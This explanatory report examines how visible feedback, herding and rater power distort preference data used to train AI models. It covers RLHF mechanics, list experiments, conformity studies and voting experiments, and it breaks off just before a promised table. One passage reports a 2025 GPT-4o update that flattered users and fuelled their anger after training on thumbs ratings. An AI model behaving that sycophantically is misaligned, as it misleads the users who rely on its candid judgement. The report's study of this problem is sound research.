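# How the visibility of feedback distorts preference data used to train AI models

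## What is preference data, and who can see the feedback in it?

Preference data are records of which AI outputs people say they prefer. Developers collect them by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better, or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. They then use the records to train chatbots. The method depends on people reporting their true preferences, but people may report something else when others can see their feedback, or when they see other people's feedback first.

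Suppose an employee of a furniture company asks a chatbot to assess a plan for a second shop, and it offers two answers. In one, it states flatly that the shop will lose money because the forecast sales can't cover the rent. In the other, it praises the plan as ambitious and well thought out, and mentions the rent in the last line. Alone at her desk, she picks the blunt answer. A week later she makes the same comparison in the company's team channel, where her colleagues, including some who worked on the plan, can see her choice, and she picks the flattering answer.

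The two answers stayed the same and only the audience changed, which a typical dataset doesn't record. Her switch is an audience effect, a change in a person's answer caused by the belief that someone will see it. The opposite switch could happen in a firm that prides itself on being hard-headed, where someone who privately liked the encouraging answer might pick the blunt one in front of the team.

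### From a choice to a trained model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the standard training method, describes several forms of preference data: side-by-side comparisons, scores from 1 to 5 for a single answer, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the choice of one picture among several from an image generator. Developers mostly train on comparisons, which people often find easier to make reliably than scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning. Some interfaces let the rater mark how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win and a loss before training. The winning answer may still be poor or incorrect, because it only has to be preferred to the other one.

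Much of this rating is paid work. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. The *System Card* that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, published in September 2026 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data work platforms. Ordinary users also supply ratings when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. AI models now do part of the rating too, but the companies do not disclose how much. Human judgments still matter a good deal. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes preference data as central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

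The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, which can score millions of answers that no person will read.

The link between choices and scores is usually a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

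$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(u_A - u_B)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are single numbers representing how much answers A and B are worth to the rater. Suppose the blunt answer has $u_A = 2$ and the flattering one has $u_B = 1$, a difference of 1. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. Here $z$ is the difference in worth, so $P$ is about 0.73, and raters should pick the blunt answer in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Two answers of equal worth give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so values of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

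Nobody can observe $u_A$ or $u_B$, so training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r$, as an estimate of $u$. For each recorded pair, the training program computes a loss,

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

and adjusts the model to make it smaller. If the reward model currently scores the blunt answer one point higher and the rater chose it, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the flattering answer, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment is larger. Over many such pairs the scores settle where they best match the choices. When 73 raters in 100 pick the blunt answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1, and when 50 do, it is zero. Nothing in this calculation separates a share that fell because the answer was worse from a share that fell because colleagues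 were watching.

In the last step, developers train the chatbot to maximise its average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty limits how far the training can exploit errors in the reward model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. The pairs still reflect whatever swayed the rater, so this method has the same problem.

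Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can visibly affect a finished product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Those users were rating responses in their own chats, without colleagues looking on, so the episode is not evidence of how an audience affects feedback.

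RLHF relies on an assumption about what a click means, which Ghafouri and colleagues break into three parts: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many answers recovers the truth where people disagree. Visibility threatens the second part. The furniture employee seems to have had a preference that the comparison in the team channel failed to capture.

Combining more answers may not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment". They argue that influences tend to cancel out over many labels if they push raters in different directions, but not if they push most raters the same way, however many labels a developer buys. Their paper presents a hypothesis about raters under stress. Applying it to raters with an audience is an inference, though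 a short one, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the influence.

### Three kinds of visibility

People often use "public feedback" for three situations without distinguishing them: other people can see who gave a rating, the rater can see earlier ratings, or someone with power over the rater can see the rating. Each can occur without the others, and each distorts answers differently.

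The team channel exposes the rater's name to her peers. The likely result is social desirability bias, the shift of answers towards what the respondent thinks others approve of. Real products come close to this set-up. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, advises developers of AI apps for Slack to let users rate answers with buttons or emoji reactions. Slack recommends the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions for a manager's sign-off on a project, and that only works if people can see who reacted. In a shared channel, then, a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer looks just like a thumbs-down on a colleague's proposal. (Salesforce suggests using the written comments that go with poor ratings to improve an app's prompts, which is not the same as training a model on them.)

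An anonymous rater may still see that forty people have already given an answer a thumbs-up. She may add another because she assumes they noticed something she missed, or because agreeing takes less effort than judging the answer herself. This is herding, the shift of later ratings towards earlier ones that the rater has seen, and anonymity doesn't prevent it. Herding also does a different kind of damage by making ratings depend on one another. A few early votes, possibly due to chance, can shift all the later ones, and a hundred ratings then carry much less information than a hundred independent opinions.

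Power changes the stakes, because the person who sees the rating can do something about it. Who that person is makes a difference:

- The rated party is the person, business or AI system that a rating is about. A seller who can see a bad rating may retaliate, or may simply be hurt, and buyers who expect this will be kinder than they feel. If enough of them do it, the result is rating inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in satisfaction. A chatbot is an unlikely candidate for revenge, but the colleague who built the company's chatbot is not.
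- An employer may have paid for the tool that its staff are rating. Staff may then praise it, or keep quiet about its failures, or avoid rating any conversation that they would not want a manager to read.
- A quality checker decides whether a paid rater keeps getting work. Some checkers use consensus scoring, which means judging raters by how often they agree with the majority or the final outcome. A rater who knows this has a reason to stop asking which answer is better and to start guessing which one the others will pick.

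Some employers can see the feedback their employees give on AI products. Microsoft, for example, tells people who use its Copilot assistant at work or school that their IT administrator can view their feedback, including their name and some of the content they attach. Microsoft says it uses the feedback to improve Copilot but does not specify whether that includes training a model. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether labels from a workplace carry over to the people who will use the product.

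A single emoji reaction can combine all of these kinds of visibility. In a busy channel, a worker sees earlier reactions before she adds her own, and her colleagues and manager, who are also in the channel, can see her name beside it.

### Private, pseudonymous and anonymous ratings

A rating is public if at least one person other than its collector can see it and link it to the rater. For example, a thumbs-down in Copilot is public if an administrator at the rater's company can open it and see her name, even if she was alone when she clicked it and no other colleague ever learns of it.

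Only the collector can link a private rating to the person who gave it, and nobody can do this for an anonymous rating, not even the collector. Companies and users often treat the two as the same, and the difference matters most when the rater is worried about the collector. A promise not to share her answer reassures her about her colleagues, but not about a collector who also decides whether she gets paid. Anonymity is hard to offer in paid work because whoever pays the raters and checks their work normally has to know who gave which answers.

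Pseudonymous ratings carry a code in place of the rater's name. Such a rating is private if only the collector can match the code to a person, but public if a client or an employer can also do so, or can recognise the rater from what she wrote, regardless of how the file is labelled.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its products for businesses, describes feedback that doesn't fit neatly into these categories. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs before using the feedback, and it may train models on it. This protects users more than storing their names with the feedback would, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity. People put names, employers and draft contracts into their conversations, and a reader might work out who the user was.

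Hiding how many people gave feedback is different from hiding who they are. According to Microsoft, two of its administrator roles can see who posted a piece of feedback, while other administrators can read the feedback without the name. A separate dashboard that Microsoft announced for Copilot combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the past 28 days into a satisfaction rate, so an employer can follow the overall result without seeing individuals there. A website could do the reverse, hiding the total from visitors while telling an author who disliked a post.

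Hiding the count and hiding names address different distortions. Without a visible count, later raters have less to herd towards, but a rater whose name is shown is as exposed as before. If only the names are hidden, the audience effect should weaken, but the forty thumbs-up still influence later raters. In small groups, an overall rate can reveal individual ratings even without names. Microsoft lets administrators filter the satisfaction rate by job function, and if a filter ever left a team of four with a rate of zero, the manager would know how everyone who had rated felt.

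These labels describe who can actually see a rating, but an audience effect depends on who the rater thinks can see it. An employee who doesn't know that administrators can read her feedback will rate as if it were private. An employee who wrongly suspects that her manager can trace an anonymous survey will be less candid.

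## How much do answers change when others can see them?

Answers usually change by less than ten percentage points when others can see them, and on some sensitive subjects the change is too small to detect. Larger changes come mostly from places where an honest answer could get someone into trouble. Nearly all the evidence concerns political opinions and admissions of bad behaviour. None of the people in these studies were rating AI outputs, so applying the results to preference data is an inference.

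### When an audience matters

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, proposed what they call a social reference theory of survey answers. The "social referent" is whoever the respondent has in mind while answering, such as an interviewer, a spouse within earshot or the government. They prefer the term sensitivity bias to social desirability bias, because some people misreport to avoid a fine or a beating and not to look good. On their account, a person distorts an answer only when four conditions hold at once. The furniture company's employee, choosing the flattering answer in the team channel, plausibly meets all of them:

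1. She has someone in mind. As she compares the two answers, she thinks of the colleagues who drew up the plan for the second shop.
2. She believes they can learn her choice, exactly or roughly. Her name is next to it.
3. She believes they favour a particular answer. They worked on the plan, so she assumes they would like to see it praised.
4. She expects a cost for giving a different one. Nobody will fire her, but lunch could be awkward.

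Suppose the chatbot had offered two spreadsheet formulas instead. Her colleagues could still see her name, but she would have no reason to think they cared which formula she chose, so the theory predicts she would choose honestly. Plenty of preference data comes from comparisons like this. If the theory also holds for AI feedback, the distortion should be concentrated in comparisons where raters think they know which answer they are supposed to prefer.

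Respondents differ widely in who they think is watching. Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, ends by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. In the 2014–2015 round, answers ranged from the government to a private company to God, according to the supplement to Blair and colleagues' article. Paid raters have better reason to suspect that they can be identified. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on misreporting, cites a 2013 finding that the seemingly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could expose people's identities.

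People can also misreport their preferences to protect their self-image. Someone who prides herself on being hard-headed may pick the blunt answer even when she is alone, because she would be a little ashamed to prefer the other one. Bursztyn and colleagues treat this as one of three motives for misreporting, alongside fear of judgement by others and fear of material harm such as losing a job. Anonymity could help with those two fears, but not with concern for self-image, because she still knows what she chose.

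Researchers usually measure the distortion as the share of people who report something minus the share for whom it is true. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the flattering answer, and 10 of the other 40 say they do too. The reported share is then 70%, a bias of ten points. A ten-point bias can therefore mean that a quarter of the raters who didn't prefer the flattering answer said they did.

### How a list experiment works

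Researchers need the true share to calculate the bias, but they rarely have it. They often use a list experiment instead, which lets people admit to something without the interviewer knowing that they have.

A survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election and analysed by the political scientist Eric Kramon shows how it works. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group a list of four things that might have happened to them during the campaign, such as seeing posters or meeting a politician. They asked only how many of the four had happened, not which. A different group heard the same list with a fifth item, voting for a party or politician because of a gift of money. Someone in this group who answered "two" might have sold her vote, or might just have seen posters and met a politician.

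The 622 people with the short list gave an average count of 1.730, and the 569 with the longer one averaged 1.965. Because the groups were random, both should have had about the same experience of the first four items, so the difference of 0.235 means an estimated 23.5% of voters said yes to the fifth. When interviewers asked directly, only 7.6% admitted it.

Another group of 653 people got a milder fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician. Their average was 1.934, which implies that 20.4% had received money, and 23.0% said so when asked directly. So Kenyans seem to have been willing to say that a politician had given them money, but much less willing to say that it had influenced their vote.

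Taken literally, these estimates mean that more people sold their votes than received any money, which can't be right. Each list estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about five points, so the three-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. The 16-point gap between the list and direct estimates of vote selling is much harder to explain by chance.

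The list doesn't always hide people's answers either. Eight people said that all five things on the vote-selling list had happened to them, which revealed their answer about vote-selling.

### The price of an honest answer

The list removes some bias but adds a great deal of noise. Only half the sample hears the sensitive item, and their answers to it are combined with their answers about posters and newspapers. Blair and colleagues calculated that in a typical survey of 2,000 people, a direct question has a standard error of 1.10 points and a list experiment has one of 4.09. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the list has about 14 times the variance, and a researcher would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of the direct question.

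Whether this is worth paying depends on the size of the bias. A standard measure of total error adds the square of the bias to the variance. Assuming that the list has no bias, the two methods do equally well when

$$\text{bias}^2 + 1.10^2 = 4.09^2,$$

which gives a bias of about 3.9 points. If the direct question is off by less than that, it will on average land closer to the truth than the list, even though some respondents are lying. With 1,000 people the break-even point rises to 5.6 points. By this test, 98 of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues examined were too small, and their researchers would probably have done better just to ask.

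List experiments could help a developer find out how much an audience distorts a set of ratings, but they couldn't supply the ratings. Training a reward model takes individual choices, and a list experiment estimates only the share of a group that holds a view.

### What 264 experiments found

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not. The 264 they analysed all had a direct question for comparison, on a subject researchers expected people to misreport. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the direct answers and the list results for the subjects with the most studies. A minus sign means fewer people admitted to something when asked directly than the list experiments suggested, and a plus sign means more people claimed it.

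| Subject | Expected error | Average bias | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Hostile attitudes to gay people | Underreporting | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
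| Tolerant attitudes to gay people | Overreporting | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |

These averages agree with *Errata*, a later note that corrects eleven errors in the article's prose. For example, the article gave the bias for hostile attitudes to gay people as +2 points, but the correct figure is −1.0. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

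The bias is largest in dictatorships, as the theory predicts. A citizen there knows which answer the regime wants, may suspect that it can get hold of the survey, and could go to prison for the wrong answer. But the average of 14 points covers results that are hard to reconcile. In March 2015, about 90% of Russians in one survey told interviewers that they approved of the president's work, while a list experiment put the true figure at 46%, a gap of 43 points. Another team measured support for Vladimir Putin by name in the same month and found 88% when interviewers asked directly and 79 or 80% in list experiments, a gap of about nine points. Changes in public opinion can't explain much of the difference between the two gaps, so the design of the lists probably does.

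People don't always give wrong answers because others can see them. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. List experiments suggest that embarrassment accounts for at most a small part of such gaps, and Blair and colleagues attribute much of the rest to memory. People who usually vote may misremember an election they skipped. Similarly, keeping ratings private won't correct the mistake of a rater who misreads an answer.

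The near-zero results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who offer two explanations. Respondents may hold the views they report, at least on the narrow questions asked, or the list may not give them enough cover to admit views they would otherwise hide. The estimates are also noisy. In one American survey from 1994, the list estimate of how many people would be upset by a black family moving in next door was minus 4.6%. Blair and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that average biases as large as 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most subjects. Smaller biases could still exist that list experiments are too weak to detect.

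An average effect near zero can also hide large biases in opposite directions. Blair and colleagues point out that people may conceal racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Similarly, someone who pooled AI feedback from the furniture company with feedback from a firm where colleagues favour bluntness might find no audience effect, even though raters at both firms misreported their views.

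### Checking answers against records

The accuracy of the estimates in the table depends on the lists used to produce them, since Blair and colleagues had no independent record of the truth for most subjects. Bursztyn and colleagues avoided this problem by focusing on studies in which each person's answer could be checked against a record or an observed act.

In these studies, respondents who have done something disreputable often deny it, while those who haven't seldom claim they have. Ordinary carelessness would produce both kinds of error. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax when asked directly. In some studies, self-reports of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating in experiments came to less than half the true figure.

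This looks much worse than the biases of under ten points in the list experiments, partly because the results are measured differently. If 10% of people have done something and 5% admit it, half the behaviour is missing from the data, but the bias is only five points. Tax evaders also risk prosecution, while most people who rate a chatbot risk only mild disapproval. People answer fairly accurately on less dangerous subjects. Across five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers about voting agreed with the official register.

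Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer questions about their academic record by phone to an interviewer, by phone to an automated system, or on the web. They then compared the answers with the university's files. Graduates reported sensitive information more often and more accurately on the web than to an interviewer. Results for the automated phone system were in between.

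In a similar experiment described by Bursztyn and colleagues, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web survey after Norway's 2019 local elections and compared their answers with the register of who had voted. Overreporting was 4.2% by phone and 2.8% on the web, while underreporting was 0.3% in both. Removing the interviewer therefore reduced overreporting by about a third. Self-image, poor memory, or doubts about who would read the web answers could explain the rest.

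Most people who rate AI outputs do it by clicking on a screen, which resembles the web condition. If the results carry over, visibility should distort feedback relatively little when someone clicks thumbs-down in a private chat, and more when they post a reaction in a team channel. The result for the automated phone system suggests that feedback given to a voice assistant that asks aloud whether its answer helped might fall between the two, although nobody in that experiment was judging the machine.

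### When the remedy makes things worse

Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments against individual records, and in both the list performed worse than a direct question. About 18% of Ugandan firms' reports of evading tax were false with the list method, compared with 5% with the direct question. The researchers attributed this to confusion about the task. In a study of voter turnout, Kuhn and Vivyan concluded that some people had given a plausible number without considering the list.

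This matters for the results in the table because guessing also biases the estimates. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 will average 2, and people who pick from 0 to 5 will average 2.5. The difference is 0.5, so a sample of pure guessers would give an estimate of 50% whatever the true figure. Even a few guessers pull the estimate toward 50%, which makes a rare behaviour look more common than it is and a popular opinion look less common. A researcher comparing the list with honest direct answers would then see underreporting of the behaviour and overreporting of the opinion, the same pattern that social desirability bias produces.

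It is hard to say how many people guess. If one person in ten guessed, an opinion that 90% really held would come out at 86%, an error that would explain only a small part of the larger Russian gap. In the method's favour, Blair and colleagues found no sign that the sensitive item had changed people's answers to the harmless ones in 160 of the 166 list experiments with enough data to test. The biases in their table are probably real on average for vote buying and authoritarian regimes, but their sizes are less certain than the printed intervals suggest.

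Simpler remedies can also backfire. Assurances of anonymity often help, but Bursztyn and colleagues warn that emphasising them heavily may make people think the question is sensitive and put them on their guard. For example, a rating screen that assured users three times that their boss would never see their feedback might well make them think about their boss. Randomised response, which uses something like a coin toss to conceal individual answers, has performed poorly in many of the studies that checked answers against records.

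### Students who thought their names might be shared

In an online experiment, Braghieri (2021, *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*) asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as removing Confederate statues, trigger warnings in classrooms and reparations for slavery. This is closer to choosing between two paragraphs of text than surveys about bribery and tax are, because the experiment dealt with opinions and changed little except who the students expected to see their answers.

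Braghieri assured one randomly chosen group that their answers would stay anonymous. He hinted to the other group that other students in the study might see their answers together with their names. He had already run a separate survey to find out which end of each scale students considered more acceptable on campus.

Answers in the public group were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread, were three points on the 0–10 scale, the shift would be about 0.7 of a point. Braghieri also asked an open question about whether it was acceptable to disrupt talks by controversial speakers. Students in the public group were more likely to defend the disruptions and less likely to bring up free speech.

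Students who called themselves moderate or conservative shifted significantly more than those who called themselves liberal, presumably because the acceptable answer was further from what they thought. The gap between the two groups' answers was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so the public answers made the campus look more united than it was.

Braghieri also asked how much one could still learn about students from their public answers. He couldn't observe their true opinions, so he tested how well the answers predicted other things, such as their demographic characteristics and choices they made with money at stake. In the plan for a later version of the experiment, students decided how much of a possible $100 prize to share with Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for LGBTQ inclusion in sport. They did so before learning whether their survey answers would be private,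 so knowing that others would see those answers couldn't have affected the donation.

The private answers were better predictors than the public ones. Braghieri's 2021 working paper compared them using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and found it was 25 to 50% lower for public answers. He extended the study to the San Diego campus and published it in the *American Economic Review* (Braghieri, 2024). Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, puts the loss of information in the published study at 30 to 50%. The published abstract confirms the main findings but doesn't give their sizes, so the 0.24 figure is best read as the working paper's result for a single campus.

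The average answer thus shifted only modestly, but the answers lost considerable information. This is probably the most important result here for preference data, because models are trained on the differences between ratings, which can be lost even when the average changes little. Braghieri chose topics on which students feel watched, though, and an audience would presumably have less effect on a comparison of two summaries of a phone manual.

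### When the private opinion can be recovered

Misreported answers can still be informative if readers know how to adjust for the misreporting. Readers of job references, for example, know that "satisfactory" is bad news. In a mathematical model published with the 2024 article, Braghieri works out when this adjustment is possible.

In the model, a person has a private opinion $\pi$ and makes a public statement $x$. Higher numbers stand for more socially approved opinions. She chooses $x$ to maximise

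$$\varsigma \cdot s \cdot r \cdot E(\pi \mid x) - c(x, \pi).$$

$E(\pi \mid x)$ is the audience's best guess at her real opinion after hearing her statement. How much she gains from a flattering guess depends on the product of how much she cares about her image ($\varsigma$), how sensitive the topic is ($s$), and what fraction of the audience she expects to hear her statement ($r$). The last term, $c(x, \pi)$, is the discomfort of saying something she doesn't believe, which is zero for an honest answer and grows as her statement moves further from her real opinion.

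Suppose a person's image matters to her with a weight of 1, the topic is as sensitive as possible ($s = 1$), and overstating her opinion by one point causes her 0.6 in discomfort. If everyone will hear and believe her, an extra point gains her 1, so she exaggerates. If only half the audience will hear, it gains her 0.5, so she tells the truth. Because sensitivity and visibility are multiplied, a large audience has no effect if the topic isn't sensitive at all, much as in the theory of Blair and colleagues. Braghieri also proves that nobody misreports below a certain combination of sensitivity and visibility, and that some people do above it.

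An audience's ability to infer private answers from public ones depends on whether everyone distorts to the same degree. If every student adds 2 points in public, a listener can subtract 2 to turn a public 7 into a private 5, so no information is lost even though every public answer is false.

This stops working at the top of the scale. Students with private opinions of 8, 9 and 10 all say 10 because the scale goes no higher, so the listener can't tell them apart. Braghieri calls this pooling, and it corresponds to the everyday idea of conformity, in which people with different opinions all make the same approved statement.

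When students distort their answers by different amounts, answers all along the scale become less reliable. Suppose half the students add nothing and the other half add 4. A public 7 could then be a private 7 from a student who doesn't care what people think, or a private 3 from one who does. If private 3s are three times as common as private 7s, a public 7 has a 75% chance of being a private 3. The order of the answers also becomes unreliable, since a student at 5 who adds 4 will appear more enthusiastic than an honest student at 7. Braghieri calls this scrambling.

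The average shift in that example is still 2 points, so a listener who knew this could subtract 2 from the group's average to get the true average, but she couldn't tell what each person believed. Correcting a poll is therefore much easier than correcting individual answers, and training datasets consist of individual answers.

Braghieri shows that an audience could in theory make answers more informative if people use the scale differently. If one student's 7 means the same as another's 5, social pressure could happen to offset that difference. On the Californian campuses, though, the audience made answers less informative overall.

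Correcting the answers also requires knowing how much people distort them. Braghieri tested whether other students could judge this by showing them the public answers, asking them to predict the private ones, and paying them for accuracy. They estimated the average shift fairly well, but most failed to identify political ideology as the main difference between students who shifted a lot and those who shifted a little. Many expected larger shifts among white students and among men, contrary to the results. They also took public agreement with certain statements as much stronger evidence of a speaker's politics than it was.

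AI feedback usually carries less information than a 0–10 rating because raters choose between only two options. A rater can't exaggerate by 2 points; she either reports her preference or switches, and a switched choice looks exactly like a sincere one. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters privately prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one, and that one in five of those 73 switches in front of colleagues. The blunt answer then gets about 58 votes and the flattering one 42. A developer who knew the switching rate could divide 58 by 0.8 to recover the original share, but couldn't tell which 15 or so of the 42 votes were insincere. If the rate varied between questions or teams, the developer would need a separate estimate for each to recover even the share.

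## How does seeing earlier ratings change later ones?

People who can see earlier ratings usually move their own towards them, even when they rate anonymously. On one news site, a single fake upvote raised the final scores of comments by 25% on average. The extent of the harm is less clear, because early mistakes sometimes fade and groups can become more accurate when their members see one another's answers, especially if everyone has answered alone first. The results are worse when people choose between two options, which is the format of most preference data. Like the survey evidence, these studies did not involve ratings of AI outputs.

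### Why people follow earlier ratings

If forty colleagues have already given the flattering assessment a thumbs-up, the furniture company's employee might take their votes as evidence, or she might not want to be the one who disagrees. *A normative theory of luck* calls these the informational and normative aspects of social influence.

People can go against what they plainly see in order to fit in. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch (1951), participants went along with other group members' obviously wrong judgements. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) repeated the experiment with some participants face to face and others anonymous. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group did so significantly less. Hiding raters' names should therefore reduce herding but not eliminate it. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory study of multiple-choice questions, also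 found substantial influence among anonymous participants who saw only a summary of the group's answers, even on questions of pure logic.

The employee's motive affects what her vote means. If she votes to fit in, she misreports her opinion, as she did in the team channel. If the forty votes persuade her, her vote is sincere but mostly repeats her colleagues' judgement. Relying on their votes may be sensible when she is asked which answer is correct, but they are much weaker evidence of which answer she prefers.

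### How sensible raters can settle on the wrong answer

People can herd without being timid or foolish. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that people who care only about being right can still end up wrong by copying one another.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and raters choose between them one at a time. Each rater has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. She sees all the earlier choices but not the hunches behind them, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, she flips a coin.

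The first rater follows her hunch. The second follows his if it matches her choice, and flips a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both have chosen B and the third rater's hunch is A. Her hunch and the first B vote cancel out. The second vote is still evidence for B, because a rater with a B hunch would always have chosen B at that point, while one with an A hunch would have done so only half the time. So the third rater chooses B whichever hunch she has.

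Her vote therefore gives the fourth rater no new information. He is in the same position as she was, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him, which is called an informational cascade. A thousand votes for B would contain no more information than the first two.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two votes:

$$P(\text{both right}) = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.595$$

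$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.195$$

In the remaining 21% of cases the two votes differ and cancel out, so the third rater starts afresh. The overall chance of settling on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{0.195}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 0.25.$$

When people can see earlier votes, more than 95% of sequences lock in within four votes. If 101 people with the same hunches voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 13 times in a million.

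Copying helps the individual slightly. Someone who joins late and copies earlier ratings is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she had relied on her own hunch. But copying hurts the group because her hunch is never recorded.

Real people don't follow the model exactly, but an experiment by Frey and van de Rijt produced the same pattern. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, an article from the European University Institute, participants took turns saying which of two answers they thought was correct. Their individual votes were more accurate on average than votes cast alone, but their majorities were wrong more often. The loss varied by session. The *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* reports that in one session the majority was right on 17 of 25 questions when people saw earlier votes and on 24 when they didn't, while in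 another the counts were 21 and 22. Majorities of independent voters were right more often in every session except one, which was a tie.

The researchers also ran an online version in which 100 people answered each question. On an easy question, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes. On a hard one, a mistaken early majority remained after all 100 had voted.

### What one random vote does

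A comment on a website may get a run of upvotes because it is good, so the upvotes don't prove that voters are copying each other. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, avoided this problem by assigning the first vote at random on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They gave some comments a fake upvote, gave others a fake downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments.

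The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted a comment, 66 would have done so after the fake vote. Comments with a fake upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to finish with a very high rating.

Fake downvotes led to more downvotes, but also to extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them. The two responses cancelled out, so the final ratings were about the same as for untouched comments. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested that the asymmetry between the effects of fake upvotes and fake downvotes would be less puzzling if the site's users tended to be positive. The result doesn't show that readers would correct a pile-on of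 dislikes, which is a much stronger signal than a single downvote.

Upvotes led to herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics, IT, general news or "fun". Herding also depended on whether the reader regarded the comment's author as a friend or an enemy. The researchers couldn't explain why some topics showed no herding, so it is hard to guess how strongly people would herd when rating a chatbot's answer about, say, tax or poetry.

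### Changed opinions and changed turnout

A comment's score can rise because more people vote on it, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten readers normally vote on a comment, seven up and three down, for a score of +4. If a fake upvote draws attention to the comment and twenty readers vote in the same proportions, the score doubles to +8. It would also reach +8 if only the original ten voted and two of them switched from down to up.

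The share of upvotes separates these two cases, since it stays at 70% in one and rises to 90% in the other. But the share could also rise if the fake vote mainly encouraged people who already liked the comment to vote. To rule this out, researchers need to know who is voting and how they usually vote.

Muchnik and colleagues tracked when the same users upvoted, downvoted or did neither, so they could check whether the effect came from higher turnout or changed opinions. They concluded that both had contributed. Taylor explains in a blog post about the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the fake votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that they brought in a different type of voter. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users. He concludes that changed opinion was "at least one significant component" of the effect, but does not say it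 was the main one.

Who chooses to rate probably matters less for paid comparisons of AI outputs, because raters have to answer every question they get, but it could matter a lot for optional thumbs buttons. If a visible thumbs-up encouraged satisfied users to add their own, an answer could look better even if every vote were sincere.

### A repeat on Reddit, with different results

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone new posts and comments, then recorded their scores four days later. The table shows the change in average final score, excluding the program's own vote.

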